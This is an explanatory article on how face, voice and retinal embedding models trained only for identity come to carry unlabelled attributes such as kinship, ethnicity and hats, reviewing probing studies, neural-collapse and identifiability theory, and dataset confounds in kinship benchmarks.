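# Untrained Capabilities in Embedding Models and How to Detect Them

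## How embedding models are trained and what counts as an untrained capability

Embedding models are neural networks that turn an input, such as a photograph of a face, a clip of speech or a chest X-ray, into a fixed-length list of numbers. A computer can then compare two inputs by comparing their lists. Most face and voice recognition works this way. Engineers usually train face and voice models on one task, determining whether two inputs come from the same person, but the lists often contain other information.

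One example is ReDimNet, a network that its developers trained only to tell speakers apart. In *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) found that its error rate at this task was 5.26% when the two speakers were strangers and 9.83% when they were relatives. The network therefore scores relatives as more alike than strangers, although nobody gave it any information about families.

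### From a recording to a decision

The encoder is the part of the network that converts an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) describes a trained model as an encoder E, which turns the input x into z = E(x), followed by a classifier C, which turns z into an answer. In face recognition, the classifier can only name people from the training set, but the system must also recognize new faces. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) therefore discards the classifier after training and keeps the encoder, which outputs 512 numbers per face. Google's earlier model, described in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), outputs 128. Training shapes only how whole vectors lie in relation to one another, so none of the individual numbers has an assigned meaning.

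The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An operator picks a threshold, and the system classifies any pair that scores above it as the same person. FaceNet uses squared distance instead, but it scales every embedding to length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos. In one illustration with faces under varied pose and lighting, Schroff and colleagues classify every pair correctly with a squared-distance threshold of 1.1, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.45.

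### Two losses and one kind of label

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the encoder's output departs from what the designers want. Training an encoder so that distance reflects a chosen relation goes by the name of metric learning. FaceNet's version, the triplet loss, takes three photographs at a time: an anchor a, a positive p of the same person, and a negative n of someone else. With d for the squared distance between two embeddings, the loss for one triplet is

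max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + margin)

and Schroff and colleagues set the margin to 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 128, with the anchor at (1, 0), a second photograph of the same woman at (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph of a stranger at (0.6, 0.8). Then d(a,p) = 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 and d(a,n) = 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. The loss is max(0, 0.40 − 0.80 + 0.2) = 0, so this triplet does not change the encoder. If the stranger is replaced by the woman's sister, at (0.8, −0.6), the sister's distance from the anchor is only 0.40. The loss is then 0.2, and training adjusts the encoder to bring the woman's two photographs together and push the sister's away. Once those two distances reach, for example, 0.30 and 0.50, the loss is zero again and the triplet no longer changes the encoder.

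Identity is the only label in this procedure, so the sister and the stranger both count as "a different person". The sister can still end up at 0.50 and the stranger at 0.80 with zero loss for both, because the formula neither rewards nor penalises that ordering. The way FaceNet's triplets are chosen should even work against family resemblance. Most triplets are as easy as the stranger's, so Schroff and colleagues search batches of about 1,800 faces for negatives close to the anchor. If a batch contains a relative, the search presumably finds the relative before it finds a stranger.

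ArcFace replaces triplets with a classification task. Deng and colleagues trained on sets that include one of 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people, and the last layer of their network stores one direction for each person, which acts as that person's centre. For an image of person y, let θ_y be the angle between the embedding and the centre of y, and θ_j the angle to the centre of some other person j. The loss for that image is

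−log [ exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

where the sum runs over everyone except y. The fraction is the probability that the classifier assigns to the right person, and s, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, sharpens it. The angular margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29°, and it makes the task harder on purpose. An embedding 30° from its own centre counts as if it were 59° away, so every other centre must be more than 59° away before the right person comes out ahead. *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022) applies the same formula to voices.

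This loss never reaches exactly zero, but it comes close enough to leave the same freedom. In the example above, a rival centre at 75° adds less than one ten-millionth to the loss, and a centre at 90° adds even less, so training barely favours one position over the other. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point for the triplet loss that any arrangement of identities is equally good as long as they are far enough apart. In one ArcFace model, the paper reports an average cosine distance of 0.29 between photographs of the same person and 0.996 between photographs of different people, where 1 means a right angle. Some pairs of different people can still be consistently closer than that average, and these differences can reveal an unlabelled attribute.

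### How to read the scores

A system that uses a threshold can wrongly reject two recordings of the same person (a miss) or wrongly accept recordings of two different people (a false alarm). Raising the similarity threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so researchers summarise a system's performance with measures that do not depend on where an operator sets the threshold.

| Measure | Definition | Chance level | Example |
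|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate (EER) | Error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent | 50% | At 10%, the system rejects 10 of 100 same-person pairs and accepts 10 of 100 different-person pairs |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | 0.5 | At 0.8, a pair of relatives outscores a pair of strangers in 8 draws out of 10 |
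| Top-k accuracy | Share of cases whose correct label is among the k closest candidates | k divided by the number of candidates, if all are equally likely | With 100 candidates, guessing gives a top-5 accuracy of 5% |

Plain accuracy is easy to misread because it has no fixed chance level. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to identify people from photographs of their heads, then tested whether they could tell from two of its embeddings if both heads came from the same photograph. Their predictions were correct in 87.95% of cases. The baseline for comparison is 68.50%, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, not 50%.

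The overall EER also depends on the mix of test cases. Relatives made up only 3.4% of the different-speaker pairs in Mishra and Kinnunen's voice experiment, so ReDimNet's EER over all pairs, 5.41%, was barely above its EER for strangers and gave no sign of a family effect. An EER is also measured at a far looser threshold than most recognition systems use. At an EER of 10%, a million comparisons between strangers produce 100,000 false alarms, whereas *Achieving Better Kinship Recognition Through Better Baseline* (Shadrikov, 2020) puts the false-alarm rate of the best face verification models at around one in a million. An attribute can therefore be detectable well above chance in a test but still be of little use for judging individual pairs.

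### Four claims that are easy to run together

If a researcher reports that a face encoder "knows" who is related to whom, the claim could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the attribute is present in the vector, meaning that embeddings vary statistically with it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what different fields mean by "representation", notes that on the most permissive view any non-constant function of the input represents it. The review uses the retina to show how little this may mean. Retinal signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to read off. Presence is also hard to rule out. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), which tried to predict 113 attributes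 from face embeddings, points out that a prediction may fail because the pattern does not exist, because it is too complex for the classifier, or because the data are inadequate.

Showing that a probe can decode the attribute takes more work. A researcher trains the probe, a small classifier, on a frozen encoder's embeddings of examples whose attribute is known, then tests it on new examples. Song and Shmatikov obtained their result on shared photographs this way. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as the encoder. Researchers therefore need controls before they can credit the score to the encoder.

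In a zero-shot result, the embedding performs the new task without a probe or any further training, typically through the similarity score it already supports. Shadrikov applied a threshold to the cosine similarity between ArcFace embeddings of two faces to judge whether the people were kin, with an average accuracy of 70%. Training the encoder further on family labels (fine-tuning) raised this to 78%. The 70% result still required a little labelled data, because Shadrikov chose the threshold using pairs whose kinship was known.

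A model relies on an attribute when it uses that attribute to carry out its own task. This is a causal claim, and decoding the attribute does not establish it. Belinkov describes an experiment on language models in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task, but a probe could still predict it from the model's internal states. Showing reliance requires an intervention, such as altering the attribute while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the identity decision changes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that draw the same distinction. The Information criterion is that internal activity bears information about a property, and the Use criterion is that the system uses this information to perform a given task. According to *Map Users and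 Mapmakers* (2026), a probe's result can still support a broader conclusion about a system when causal evidence or background theory accompanies it.

For ReDimNet, some of these claims are easier to establish than others. Without extra training, its cosine scores are higher for pairs of relatives than for pairs of strangers, so the embedding must contain information about kinship and has some zero-shot power to detect it. Whether the network relies on that information is harder to judge. The same score decides identity, so whatever relatives have in common harms the network's performance on its own task by adding false alarms. But the shared features may be the shape of the vocal tract or an accent, and the network could respond to those without a separate representation of family.

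### Which of these is a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They had large language models in mind, whose success depends heavily on the prompt and the settings. An encoder has no prompt, so the nearest equivalent to trying is to compare its vectors by distance, as they were trained to be compared. On that reading, zero-shot performance is a capability in the full sense.

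Success on a task must also pass a test that Harding and Sharadin call non-coincidence before it counts as evidence of a capability. They imagine a man who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries, but only because the forgeries he sees happen to be in worse condition. He is sorting by condition, so his success is not evidence that he can detect forgeries. The same would be true of an encoder that picks out relatives because their faces came from the same family snapshot. The shared snapshot is a confound, which is something that accompanies the attribute in the data and that a system can detect instead.

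When an attribute is decodable from embeddings, the ability to detect it belongs to the encoder and the probe together. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. Perhaps a model cannot create malware, for example, but an inexperienced programmer with access to the model can. Likewise, someone with a set of embeddings and some labelled examples may be able to detect an attribute that the encoder's own distances barely reflect, which can matter just as much for privacy. The mere presence of information in an embedding is too weak to count as a capability of any system, since there may be no practical way to extract it. Reliance concerns how the model does its existing task, and a model could rely on an attribute without being useful for detecting it.

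*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which also deals with language models, defines a capability as measurable behaviour that stays significantly above a baseline under small changes to the query and the prompt. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. By this distinction, Shadrikov's 70% on faces reflects a latent capability to the extent that it exceeds chance. The further eight points came from training on family labels, so an audit of the original encoder should not count them.

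A latent attribute is a property that someone can recover from embeddings although it was not specified in any training label or loss. Song and Shmatikov use the term "overlearning" for when a model learns sensitive attributes that are not part of its objective. Their definition excludes attributes that are just finer or coarser versions of the training labels. Kinship is therefore a doubtful case of overlearning in a model trained on identity labels, because a family is a coarser grouping of the same people. Whether two faces come from the same photograph is a clear case, since that is not a version of the identity labels.

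Writers often say that such attributes "emerge". Leroy and colleagues use the word for the separation of male from female faces that they observed in FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings, because the loss does not target it. An emergent attribute in an embedding is one that the training objective did not specify. It may develop gradually, although in discussions of large language models "emergent" often suggests an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. People may also predict an emergent attribute. Mishra and Kinnunen, for example, expected speaker embeddings to carry traces of kinship because these embeddings presumably reflect both anatomy and habits of speech.

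Researchers explain these findings in three ways. The first is that training an encoder to recognise identity removes almost everything else, because a perfect encoder would map all pictures of a person to a single point regardless of lighting, expression or age. The second is that encoders keep far more information than the task needs, so they ordinarily retain attributes that were never labelled. The third is that the apparent capability comes from flaws in the data, such as shared photographs or mismatched ages, which let a system score well without detecting the attribute.

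## Whether training for identity discards or keeps other information

The first two explanations lead to different predictions about whether a probe should find traces of a smile, a hat or a skin tone in an embedding trained for identity. Published measurements seem to support both predictions, although the results depend largely on whether an attribute changes between photographs of the same person.

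### The argument from variance

The case for discarding starts from simple arithmetic. Take one number in an embedding and record it for several photographs of several people. Its total variance is the sum of two parts: the variance of the photographs around their own person's average, and the variance of those averages around the overall average. Suppose one woman's two photographs score 0.2 and 0.4, and another woman's score 0.6 and 0.8. The four scores have a variance of 0.05. The women's averages, 0.3 and 0.7, account for 0.04 of it, and the remaining 0.01 is variation between photographs of the same woman. For whole vectors the same sum holds with covariance matrices, which record how all the coordinates vary together:

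Σ_total = Σ_between + Σ_within

Identity training uses differences between people while reducing the encoder's response to differences between photographs of the same person. If an encoder responds to smiling, the embeddings of a smiling and a solemn photograph of the same man lie further apart. That increases d(a,p) in the triplet loss and θ_y in ArcFace's loss, so training reduces the response. The same applies to lighting, head angle and hats. Photographs of one person under different conditions are enough to penalise these responses, without anyone having to list the factors.

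Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, showed how far this process can go. They trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, continuing long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The representations of each class's images contracted towards their average. These class averages moved apart until every pair formed the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(C−1) for C classes. The classifier's stored directions lined up with the averages, so it assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. They called this pattern neural collapse.

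If a face encoder collapsed completely, with people as the classes, a very strong form of the discard view would be right. Each embedding would encode only who the person was, and not, for example, whether they were smiling. Two sisters' embeddings would be exactly as far apart as two strangers'. A probe could still memorise the ancestry of each person in the training set, but this would not help it predict the ancestry of anyone new.

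A face encoder such as ArcFace cannot place every person's average embedding at an equal angle from all the others. Equal angles between C averages require at least C−1 dimensions, and ArcFace has 512 dimensions for some 85,000 people. Some people's averages must therefore lie closer together than others, plausibly because those people look alike.

### What collapse leaves behind

Face recognition also deals mostly with people who were not in the training set, and for them the contraction is only partial. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that networks that collapsed on their training data did not collapse on new images. Face encoders fit this pattern. Full collapse would reduce the distance between two photographs of the same person to zero, but Leroy and colleagues report that in FaceNet it averages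 0.67, about half the 1.38 between photographs of different people.

Training images do not always collapse either. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that within-class variance falls to about one ten-thousandth of between-class variance for handwritten digits, but remains larger than between-class variance for a reduced version of ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training on any of four datasets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

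Differences within a class can become very small compared with the distances between classes and still be detectable, because a probe can magnify them. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten categories of an image dataset into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five labels until its embeddings collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original categories and were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. Using only these sub-clusters as labels, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings that identified the ten original categories with 93% accuracy, nearly as well as a network trained on all ten. This is a favourable case, because a network must recognise both airplanes and dogs to assign their shared label, whereas it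 can identify a person without registering a smile.

Collapse seems to discard information where it occurs. Hui and colleagues describe settings in which more collapse on the training data produced features that worked worse on a new task. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) warns that the compression may limit the feature diversity a model needs to generalise.

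Even if the collapse is complete, the variance argument covers only variation between photographs of the same person. Ancestry is the same in every photograph of a person, so it adds nothing to Σ_within, the variance that training shrinks. Information about such a trait can remain in the position of each person's centre, depending on how much the encoder uses the trait to separate people.

### A retinal encoder with "limited" predictive power

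The most direct recent evidence for the discard view comes from photographs of the retina. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder built to find images filed under the wrong patient. The researchers trained it with triplet and ArcFace losses together on 227,004 photographs from the Rotterdam Study, which has followed middle-aged and older residents of one Dutch district since 1990. They counted each eye as a separate identity, for a total of 21,851 in training. For eyes it had not seen in training, the encoder ranked the correct eye first in 99.7% of searches among about 4,400 candidates.

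They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear probe, to predict eight other variables from the 512-number embedding of each test eye's best photograph. The last column below, which is not in their table, shows whether the variable can differ between photographs of the same eye.

| Variable | AUC | Groups | Eyes in probe's test set | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.933 | 4 | 1,392 | No |
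| Imaging device | 0.775 | 11 | 1,561 | Yes |
| Age, by decade | 0.751 | 6 | 1,561 | Slowly |
| Macular degeneration | 0.736 | 2 | 1,132 | Slowly |
| Sex | 0.704 | 2 | 1,560 | No |
| Glaucoma | 0.695 | 2 | 976 | Slowly |
| Hypertension | 0.631 | 2 | 1,420 | Yes |
| Smoking | 0.630 | 2 | 1,217 | Yes |

Vargas Quiros and colleagues conclude that the embeddings have "limited" power to predict these variables, and several rows support this. The results for hypertension and smoking are not far above the chance level of 0.5. The probe identified the camera only moderately well, although cameras visibly affect the image. This is expected under the variance argument, since the Rotterdam Study photographed the same eyes with different devices over the years. The age and sex results are also well below those of models built to predict age and sex from retinal images.

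The ethnicity result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The encoder reached a high AUC of 0.933 even though its developers randomly shifted the colours of the training images, which should have made pigmentation a less dependable cue. They suggest that the encoder uses retinal pigmentation because it stays constant in an eye, and that macular degeneration was the most predictable disease because its lesions make an eye easier to recognise. If they are right, the encoder kept this demographic and medical information because it helps with identification.

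The figure for ethnicity is also one of the least certain. About 97% of the study's participants are European, so if the test set has the same mix, it contains only about 40 eyes from the other three groups combined. The data was also split into training and test sets by eye rather than by person, so the probe could be trained on one person's left eye and tested on their right. This may have raised the scores for any attribute that a person's two eyes share.

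Whether the scores are "limited" also depends on what they are compared with. The encoder started from a network already trained on everyday photographs, and applying the same probe to that network would show whether identity training lowered or raised the scores. A linear probe with at most about 4,000 training examples gives only a lower bound on what someone could extract, and a more flexible probe with more data might do better.

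The probe predicted sex less well than age or camera, even though sex never changes between photographs of an eye, so constancy alone does not explain the order of the rows either. Presumably, sex affects the retina only subtly and does little to narrow down whose eye it is.

### The case for overlearning

The opposing view is that networks learn general features, and that training does little to remove the ones the task does not need. To recognise gender, for example, a network may need to detect edges, textures and the shapes of facial parts, which also carry information about other attributes. Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. Their definition also requires that these other attributes be uncorrelated with the training labels, because otherwise someone could predict them from the model's answer to its original task.

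In one experiment, Song and Shmatikov trained a small network to classify faces as male or female, using data in which race and gender were almost uncorrelated. They then trained a second network to infer race from the first network's embeddings. It was right for 62.18% of test faces, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common group.

A repeat of the experiment used gender classifiers trained on faces of only one race. The accuracy of inferring race was 61.95% after training on White faces alone, 61.99% for Black faces, 60.85% for Asian faces and 60.81% for Indian faces. These classifiers could not have learned to tell races apart from their training data, because race did not vary in it. The features they learned for recognising gender must have responded differently to people of different races.

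This result is evidence against the discard view because race varied within each gender label, so gender classifiers that removed all within-class variation would have removed the race information too. But the comparison with guessing doesn't show how much training contributed. Skin tone affects the pixels directly, so even a network with random weights would probably preserve some information about it. The experiment shows that training did not remove the race information, but testing whether training made race easier to predict would require a comparison with an untrained network or the raw pixels.

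Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers are also very different from modern face recognition models. They had three small convolutional layers, took images of 50 by 50 pixels, and chose between two labels. An encoder trained on 85,000 identities has to separate people within every gender and racial group, and its training penalises any inconsistency between its embeddings of the same person's photographs. Song and Shmatikov trained only one network on identity, and they used it only for the shared-photograph test.

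### 113 attributes in face embeddings

In 2020, Terhörst and colleagues tested whether two real face encoders, FaceNet and ArcFace, keep information other than identity. They trained a neural network to predict 113 attributes from the embeddings, using 40 labels from CelebA and 73 from LFW, and tested it on people who were not in its training data. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all test faces, and predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half of the predictions in which the network was most confident. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 were predictable, and the remaining 39 were hardly predictable.

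The balanced accuracies on all CelebA test faces show an odd pattern:

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Grey hair | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Pointy nose | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Big lips | 74.6% | 68.8% |
| Mouth slightly open | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% |

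Terhörst and colleagues found that a network could predict from a face embedding whether the person was wearing a hat, even though a hat doesn't identify anyone. The network was much worse at predicting the shape of the nose, lips and eyes, which hardly changes and should be useful for recognition. They remarked on this because face recognition systems are supposed to be robust to hats and hairstyles.

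The headline count of 74 is less informative than it looks, partly because attributes such as "male" and "eyeglasses" occur in both datasets and are counted twice. Terhörst and colleagues also removed about half of the LFW labels because they were unclear, and the remaining cases are presumably easier to tell apart. Their grades also reflect FaceNet more than ArcFace. In LFW, they grade the label "Asian" as easily predictable, with a balanced accuracy of 95.5% from FaceNet but only 66.2% from ArcFace. Terhörst and colleagues think that ArcFace's margin makes the patterns more complex and that LFW had too little data to learn them. On the much larger CelebA dataset, the two encoders perform about equally well.

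More recent work assumes that identity-trained face embeddings carry demographic attributes. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) compare ways of removing the gender and ethnicity information that can be inferred from ArcFace embeddings. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) examines whether embeddings of behavioural biometrics, such as gait and typing rhythm, also carry demographic attributes. Earlier research on these biometrics had looked for personal attributes in the raw signals, not in the embeddings.

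### Why hair survives

The variance argument can explain part of the CelebA pattern if "stable" means stable across a person's training photographs rather than for life. Leroy and colleagues tested this on 1,965 people from CelebA, with about 30 photographs each. For each of 40 attributes, they measured how much it varied among one person's photographs. They then took one photograph per person and checked whether distances between pairs that shared the attribute were distributed differently from distances between pairs that did not. In all five face encoders tested, attributes that varied less within a person tended to have more influence on distances between people. The rank correlations, from −0.57 to −0.66, show a clear tendency but leave much unexplained.

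Baldness varied little within a person, while smiling varied a lot. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Good, the Better, and the Best* that hair in general also varies little, since people in common face datasets tend to keep the same hair from one photograph to the next. Using only labels for attributes such as baldness, hair colour and fringes, without the images, they could judge whether two photographs showed the same person with about 80% accuracy. Encoding hair would therefore help an encoder trained to identify people in such data.

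Dias and colleagues also trained face encoders to suppress groups of attributes. They attached an attribute classifier to the embedding and reversed its training signal, so the encoder learned to make the classifier fail. Suppressing hair lowered average recognition accuracy from 84.66% to 84.04%, while suppressing hats and earrings raised it to 84.74%. The differences are small, but their direction suggests that hair helps these encoders recognise people and that accessories do not.

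Accessories therefore need a different explanation. Gender partly explains the results for lipstick, make-up and earrings. Terhörst and colleagues found that hardly any men in CelebA wear them, so a probe that can recognise a man can predict that he probably isn't wearing them. Many people who wear glasses wear them in nearly every photograph, which makes glasses almost as stable as hair, but neither gender nor stability explains the result for hats.

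### What theory predicts

Mathematical work on identifiability may help answer whether training for identity keeps information about other things, such as hats. This work studies when a trained encoder must recover the hidden factors behind an image, such as pose, hair colour or face shape. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) answers this for cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, of which ArcFace's loss is a variant. The paper assumes that each class has a centre in the space of hidden factors, that its images scatter evenly around that centre, that the centres are numerous and well spread out, and that different combinations of factors never produce the same image. Under these assumptions, an encoder that minimises the loss recovers all the factors up to a linear transformation, so a linear probe could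 read each of them.

The result follows from the overlap between classes. An image that lies between two people's centres could belong to either person, and the loss is lowest when the network assigns the right probability to each. To do this, the encoder has to preserve where the image lies relative to the centres. With enough centres, these relations determine the image's position completely, much as distances to several landmarks determine a place on a map.

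This theorem is compatible with neural collapse because the two results describe different situations. Collapse occurs when a network has fitted a finite set of training images without error, so none of them is still ambiguous. The theorem describes the best possible encoder for an unlimited supply of images, many of them ambiguous. A face encoder trained on millions of photographs and applied to new people probably falls somewhere between the two.

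Not every factor has to matter for the label. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that if the embedding has enough dimensions, the best encoder has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where z stands for the hidden factors and A is a fixed matrix. The term Az contains the combinations of factors that affect the probabilities of the labels, and it is always linear. The term ν(z) lies in directions that the classifier ignores. The loss does not depend on it, so it may contain anything or nothing. If the embedding has too few dimensions for all the relevant combinations, the best encoder is generally no longer linear, and a linear probe may miss information that is present.

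Applied to faces, these results suggest that the encoder keeps an attribute, even a temporary one, if it changes the odds of who the person is. Suppose a few hundred people in the training set usually wear hats and everyone else rarely does. A hat then makes it more likely that the photograph shows one of those few hundred. To get the probabilities right, the encoder has to register hats on anyone, including a new person wearing one for the first time. A smile is less informative because nearly everybody smiles in some photographs. That would explain the gap in ArcFace between hats (92.8%) and smiles (71.7%). However, this explanation is an inference from simplified models, and the theorems do not cover ArcFace's margin or the triplet loss.

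A face encoder probably has few spare dimensions in which to store information about hats, which weakens the simpler explanation based on the unconstrained term ν(z). With 85,000 centres in 512 dimensions, there may be no direction in which all the centres agree. Cosine similarity also uses the whole vector, so variation in any direction can separate two photographs of the same person. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes an allowance similar to ν(z) for models trained without labels, in which variation needs to collapse only along the directions that matter for a decision.

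Theory about contrastive training, which like the triplet loss uses matching and non-matching pairs, also supports the discard view. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, such training isolates exactly what never changes within a matching pair. For faces, a matching pair is two photographs of one person, so this is close to a proof that training for identity discards other information. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, object that factors do not divide neatly into those that change and those that do not. In their model, each factor has its own concentration, which is high if the factor barely changes within a matching pair. Hair changes occasionally, so its concentration would be somewhere in the middle. They argue that training with the usual contrastive loss tends to discard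 the factors that change most. Their alternative loss recovers more of these factors, but its embeddings were less accurate for classification.

Rusak and colleagues also derive the effect of selecting non-matching examples that resemble the anchor, as FaceNet's developers did. A factor's effective concentration is then its concentration in matching pairs minus its concentration in the selected non-matching pairs. If a trait has a concentration of 5 between photographs of the same person and 4 between a person and the selected look-alikes, its effective concentration is only 1. This agrees with the earlier expectation that FaceNet's selection works against family resemblance, and the same probably holds for ancestry. But the selection would remove such traits only if look-alikes shared them as closely as two photographs of one person do.

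Two observations still do not fit. Leroy and colleagues found that face encoders are much less invariant to head angle than to contrast or lighting, although head angle is of very little use for identifying someone. Turning the head changes almost everything visible in the image, and the encoders may be unable to compensate fully. Probes also predict nose shape poorly, although it differs between people and hardly changes for any one person. Labels such as "pointy nose" are matters of opinion, which may be enough to explain the low scores. The encoders may also represent noses less well than they could. When Dias and colleagues trained an encoder to predict two nose attributes as well as identity, its average recognition accuracy rose from 84.13% to 84.70%.

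### What would decide between the views

Both views allow permanent traits such as ancestry and sex to survive in an embedding, so choosing between them requires attributes that vary between photographs of the same person. An experimenter could train the same encoder twice on synthetic faces, once with each person's hair colour fixed and once with it assigned at random to every photograph, and then test how well a probe predicts hair colour for new people. If identity training discards information that does not identify people, the probe's accuracy should fall to near chance in the second case. If encoders keep general features regardless of their use, it should be almost as high as in the first. Intermediate versions, in which people change hair colour in 10% or 50% of their photographs, would test whether the information declines gradually, as the theory of Rusak and colleagues implies.

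Leroy and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They generated photographs of 10,000 synthetic people in which only one attribute varied, such as hair colour, age or lighting, and used them to fine-tune ArcFace and another encoder, AdaFace. In each case the encoder became more invariant to an attribute when trained on variation in that attribute than when trained on variation in any other. This supports the variance argument as a causal claim. But their measure of invariance is based on whether a change in the attribute moves neighbouring embeddings in the same direction. An encoder could score as more invariant and still contain information about the attribute that a flexible probe could extract, so the experiment needs a probe before and after fine-tuning.

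Probing before and after training would also clarify the older results. For the retinal encoder, this would mean probing the network its training started from. If that probe predicted ethnicity with an AUC of 0.98, identity training removed some of the information, since the AUC after training was 0.933. If the earlier AUC was 0.80, identity training made ethnicity easier to predict, and the encoder learned something about ethnicity that it wasn't trained to learn.

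## The case that the apparent capability comes from the data

A high probe score shows that something in the embeddings correlates with the attribute's label. Sceptics argue that the correlation often comes from how researchers collected the data. A kinship test, for example, needs photographs of relatives, and these are easiest to find in family snapshots. Suppose a researcher crops a mother and her daughter out of one snapshot, then creates an unrelated pair by matching the mother with a girl from another family's snapshot. Any sign that two faces come from the same snapshot, such as matching wallpaper, then also predicts that they are related, and a system could pass the test by detecting it.

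A sceptic of this kind can accept that embeddings carry information about kinship and still argue that a good score on such a test is no evidence that they do.

### Faces cropped from one photograph

Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid (2016), in *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets*, showed that a method can do well on KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II without measuring family resemblance. These two widely used collections pair public figures with their parents or children. The method used no training and no encoder. They converted each image to Lab, a colour space that separates lightness from colour, averaged the colour values over the image, and scored each pair by the distance between the two averages. Two faces under the same yellow lamp get similar averages whether or not the people are related. This score performed about as well as the best kinship methods of the time, and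 they advised researchers to stop using both collections unless they had a compelling reason.

That test exposes a flaw in the images but does not show what an encoder retains. Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, examined this question for face recognition features. They needed pairs of unrelated people who appeared in the same photograph, so they searched the web with 125 phrases such as "business meeting" and "sport team photos". They collected 24,827 group photographs containing 145,618 faces, which could form 914,517 pairs. For each pair, they made a counterexample by replacing one face with a face from a different group photograph.

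They passed every face through VGG-M-Face, a face recognition network with frozen weights, and took 4,096 numbers per face from one of its later layers. They then trained a small network to predict from two such vectors whether the faces came from the same photograph. On 323,236 pairs from photographs not used in training, the small network reached an AUC of 0.981 and an equal error rate of 6.97%.

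Dawson and colleagues used this classifier to test for kinship without training it on relatives. If it classified two faces as coming from the same photograph, they counted that as a prediction that the two people were related. They split each of five kinship datasets into five parts, chose the threshold on four parts and measured accuracy on the remaining one, rotating through all five. For TSKinFace, where the task is to decide whether a child belongs to a given mother and father, they scored the child against each parent and kept the higher score. The table compares their results, in per cent, with the figures they compiled from earlier publications.

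| Collection | Same-photo classifier | Average kinship method | Best kinship method | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| TSKinFace | 88.6 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 79.5 |
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8 | 78.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 67.2 |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6 | 67.2 | 74.9 | no figure |

The classifier beat the average kinship method on two collections and came within three points of it on two more. It also beat human judges on every collection that has a human score. These scores are slightly inflated because Dawson and colleagues chose the face crop that worked best on each collection, but that could hardly account for a result like 90.2%.

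On KinFaceW-II, the classifier was right for 94.8% of mother-daughter pairs but only 84.5% of father-daughter pairs. Since nobody had trained it on relatives, Dawson and colleagues think the gap is more likely due to chance, or to some relatives appearing together in photographs more often than others, than to daughters looking more like their mothers.

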